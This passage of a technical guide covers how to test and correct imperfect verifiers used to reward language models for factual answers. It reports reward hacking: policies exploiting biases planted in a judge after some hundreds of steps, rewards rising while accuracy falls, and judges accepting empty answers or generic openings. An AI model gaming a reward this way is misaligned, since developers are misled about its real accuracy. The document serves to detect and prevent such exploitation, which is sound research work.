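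Judges that read whole answers also need to be tested with cruder inputs, such as an empty answer, a single colon or a generic opening phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and generic openings raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

### Best-of-N with human grading

For this test, the policy writes, say, 16 answers to each of several hundred questions. People grade the answer the verifier scores highest and a randomly chosen one, without knowing which is which. They should record relevance and the number of supported claims as well as precision, in case the verifier is just giving short answers higher scores. Repeating the test with 4 and 64 answers per question shows how the amount of selection affects the results. If the verifier's scores keep rising with more selection but the human grades don't, the extra selection is picking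 answers the verifier overrates instead of better ones.

In 2021, WebGPT's developers had people judge best-of-64 answers, meaning those the reward model scored highest out of 64 samples, but asked about overall preference rather than factuality. A best-of-n test can miss exploits that a policy discovers only after hundreds of training steps, because every answer comes from the policy before it is trained on the verifier. Failing the test is therefore a good reason not to train on the verifier, but passing is only weak evidence that training will work.

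### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

A small human sample can correct an average calculated from many automatic verdicts. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. Counting "true" and "accepted" as 1 and "false" and "rejected" as 0, the estimate is

share of true claims = share of all claims accepted + average of (human label − verdict) over the labelled claims

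For example, suppose Verifier 1 accepts 72% of 10,000 claims, and people label a random 300 of them. They should find about 36 true claims it rejected and 12 false ones it accepted. The correction is (36 − 12)/300, or 8 points, which raises the estimated share of true claims to 80%. The formula that divides by J often uses error rates measured on another model's claims. Here the labelled claims are a random sample of the same 10,000, so the estimate is right on average even if the verifier is poor.

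However, a poor verifier saves little labour. The margin of error in this example is 4.5 points, the same as with the 300 human labels alone. Giving the verdicts about half the weight in both terms reduces it to 3.7 points. If the verifier judged 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones correctly, the margin would be 2.6 points even at full weight. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 880 of them. The method corrects only the average, so it doesn't identify which individual rewards were wrong.

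### Can a model replace an annotator?

A developer may want a model to take over some of the labelling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide, using at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare how well the model and the omitted annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
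3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the omitted annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, which allows for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The model may replace a person if it wins against at least half of them.

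Suppose the model is closer to the other annotators on 12 of 100 claims, the annotator is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. The model is then at least as close as the annotator on 92% of claims, and the annotator is at least as close as the model on 88%. With a margin of 0.1, the model wins easily (p ≈ 0.001). If the 12 and 8 are reversed, the model trails by 4 percentage points, which is still within the margin, but 100 claims are too few to establish this (p ≈ 0.09). In experiments with six models and ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets.

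The basic test has a serious weakness when used for factuality. If 90% of claims are true and each annotator independently mislabels 10%, a program that accepts every claim does exactly as well as each annotator. With enough claims, it would pass the test under any positive margin. Developers should instead use the modified test that Calderon and colleagues propose for unbalanced labels.

A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), handles such cases better. It also doesn't require the same people to label every item, which is difficult when checking one long answer takes hours. *AltRA-Test* draws at least three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures the change in agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. This is repeated on many resampled sets of items, and the model passes if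 we can be confident that it increases disagreement by no more than 10%. In the example above, the program that accepts everything would reduce alpha from 0.39 to 0.15, while the test would allow a drop of only 0.06.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations tested with the default prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. Neither test can detect errors that the model and the annotators share, and passing before training is weak evidence of how well the verifier will judge answers the policy writes later.

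### Checks during training

How often to relabel depends on how fast a policy can find a flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies took 68 to 478 steps to begin exploiting biases planted in a judge. In another, the majority answer among the policy's own attempts served as the reference, and the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Checking every 50 to 100 steps would therefore be a sensible starting point, though factuality training may behave differently.

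These checks can use small samples. Among 100 claims accepted by Verifier 1, a developer should expect five or six to be false, and would find 12 or more by chance only about 1% of the time. But labelling only accepted claims can miss a decline in the verifier. In the earlier example of drift, the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 35%, yet the share of accepted claims that were false fell from 5.6% to 4.0% because the policy was making fewer false claims. Labelling larger samples of both accepted and rejected claims, at least at the start and end of training, would reveal the decline.

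### Using the error rates to correct the reward

A developer who knows the error rates can also try to correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two methods. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by FNR and the update for a rejected one by FNR − 1. Verifier 1, with error rates of 20% and 15%, gives these values:

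| | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Average for a true answer | Average for a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Backward correction | 1.23 | −0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.65 |

The backward correction gives the right reward on average, but it divides by J, so it magnifies noise when J is small. For Verifier 2, the two possible rewards are 2.7 points apart, so each wrong verdict has a larger effect. The forward correction doesn't divide by J. On average, it lowers the probability of false answers without acting directly on true ones, which become more probable because the probabilities must add up to 1.

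Standard GRPO would cancel both corrections. Each correction only shifts and rescales the same two rewards, and GRPO removes any such change when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out that standardisation.

In their main test on mathematics, a rule-based checker supplied the reward and a small language model re-examined about 10% of its rejections. If the model overturned 10 of 40 sampled rejections, for example, and there were 400 rejections and 600 acceptances in all, they would estimate 100 false negatives and an FNR of 100/700, or 14%. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across six benchmarks:

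| Policy | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Rules, with overturned rejections rewarded | The same, with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

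The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker. Some of this gain could come from dropping the standardisation. Such corrections may also do more than remove noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports that one small Llama model did better with rewards that were lightly corrupted and then corrected than with clean ones, although this could be chance. The study estimated reward models' error rates from held-out data before correcting for them, and Gupta and Joshi put its largest gain with real reward models at 6.7 points.

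Cai and colleagues' method for estimating the false negative rate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. That is nearly true of rule-based checkers in mathematics but not of factuality verifiers, so a developer would need human labels to estimate the rate for those. The backward correction also uses the same formula that made most of Godbole and Jia's estimates worse when the error rates came from another system.

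Both corrections assume that a verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If a verifier accepts every false answer that copies the source's wording, the backward correction gives each of those answers 1.23, although they should average 0. The measured error rates can't fix this, because every accepted answer gets the same value whatever its wording. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial features of an answer predict the verifier's decisions, which would be a sign that the correction will be biased.

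The corrections sometimes work even when this assumption is wrong. In one test, the checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The uncorrected policy solved 17.6% of problems, fewer than before training, while the backward and forward corrections raised this to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, this test varied only the false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as reference answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that, with half the references wrong, every improved algorithm tested finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean data. Gupta and Joshi also say that neither correction has been tested on a false positive that the policy can exploit.

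### Grading the finished model

Changing the grader can change many verdicts without changing the conclusion. When Amatya and colleagues regraded the TruthfulQA answers with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, up to a third of the labels changed, but the large losses for FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

Testing a verifier with different evidence sources can expose different mistakes. In the 300-claim audit, VeriScore's rejections were much less reliable than its acceptances when the evidence came from the web. The two were about equally reliable with Wikipedia passages, where annotators confirmed 76% of the acceptances and 78% of the rejections. A gain is therefore more convincing if it appears with both sources.

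People should then label claims from the original and trained models, mixed together so that they can't tell which model wrote each one. If about 60% of one model's claims and 70% of the other's are true, estimating the difference to within 5 points takes about 690 claims from each.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for studies that train on automatic verdicts:

| Subject | What to report |
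|---|---|
| Verifier | Its identity, version, settings and coverage; what unit it judges; the final grader, separately |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates, or J and its margin of error, measured on what the policy itself writes when training begins and again when it finishes; whether errors are random or systematic; results of adversarial probes; invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
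| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs rewarded at random or for format alone; questions newer than the model; a test for memorised questions; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward itself is correct, not just the labels the policy generates |
| Data and release | Checks of the reference labels; filtering of any training examples copied from another model; the verdicts and code |

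Factuality papers most often fall short on the second row. The four successes described earlier, for example, all used software for the final grading. Without error rates from both the start and end of training, readers can't tell how much of a gain comes from a change in the verifier's mistakes.

Other omissions vary from paper to paper. Amatya and colleagues retrained five methods. In the original papers, FactAlign's developers tested three model families and FAITH's tested two, while FLAME's and FactGRPO's used only Llama models. FLAME's developers released no code, and the learning rate in KnowRL's released settings is ten times the published one.

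The protocol was written mainly for mathematics and code, so it leaves out some things that matter for long factual answers. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting scores that account for relevance, along with the number of claims and how often the model declines to answer. Because web search results change, researchers studying factuality should also record when they ran their searches and keep the evidence the verifier received.
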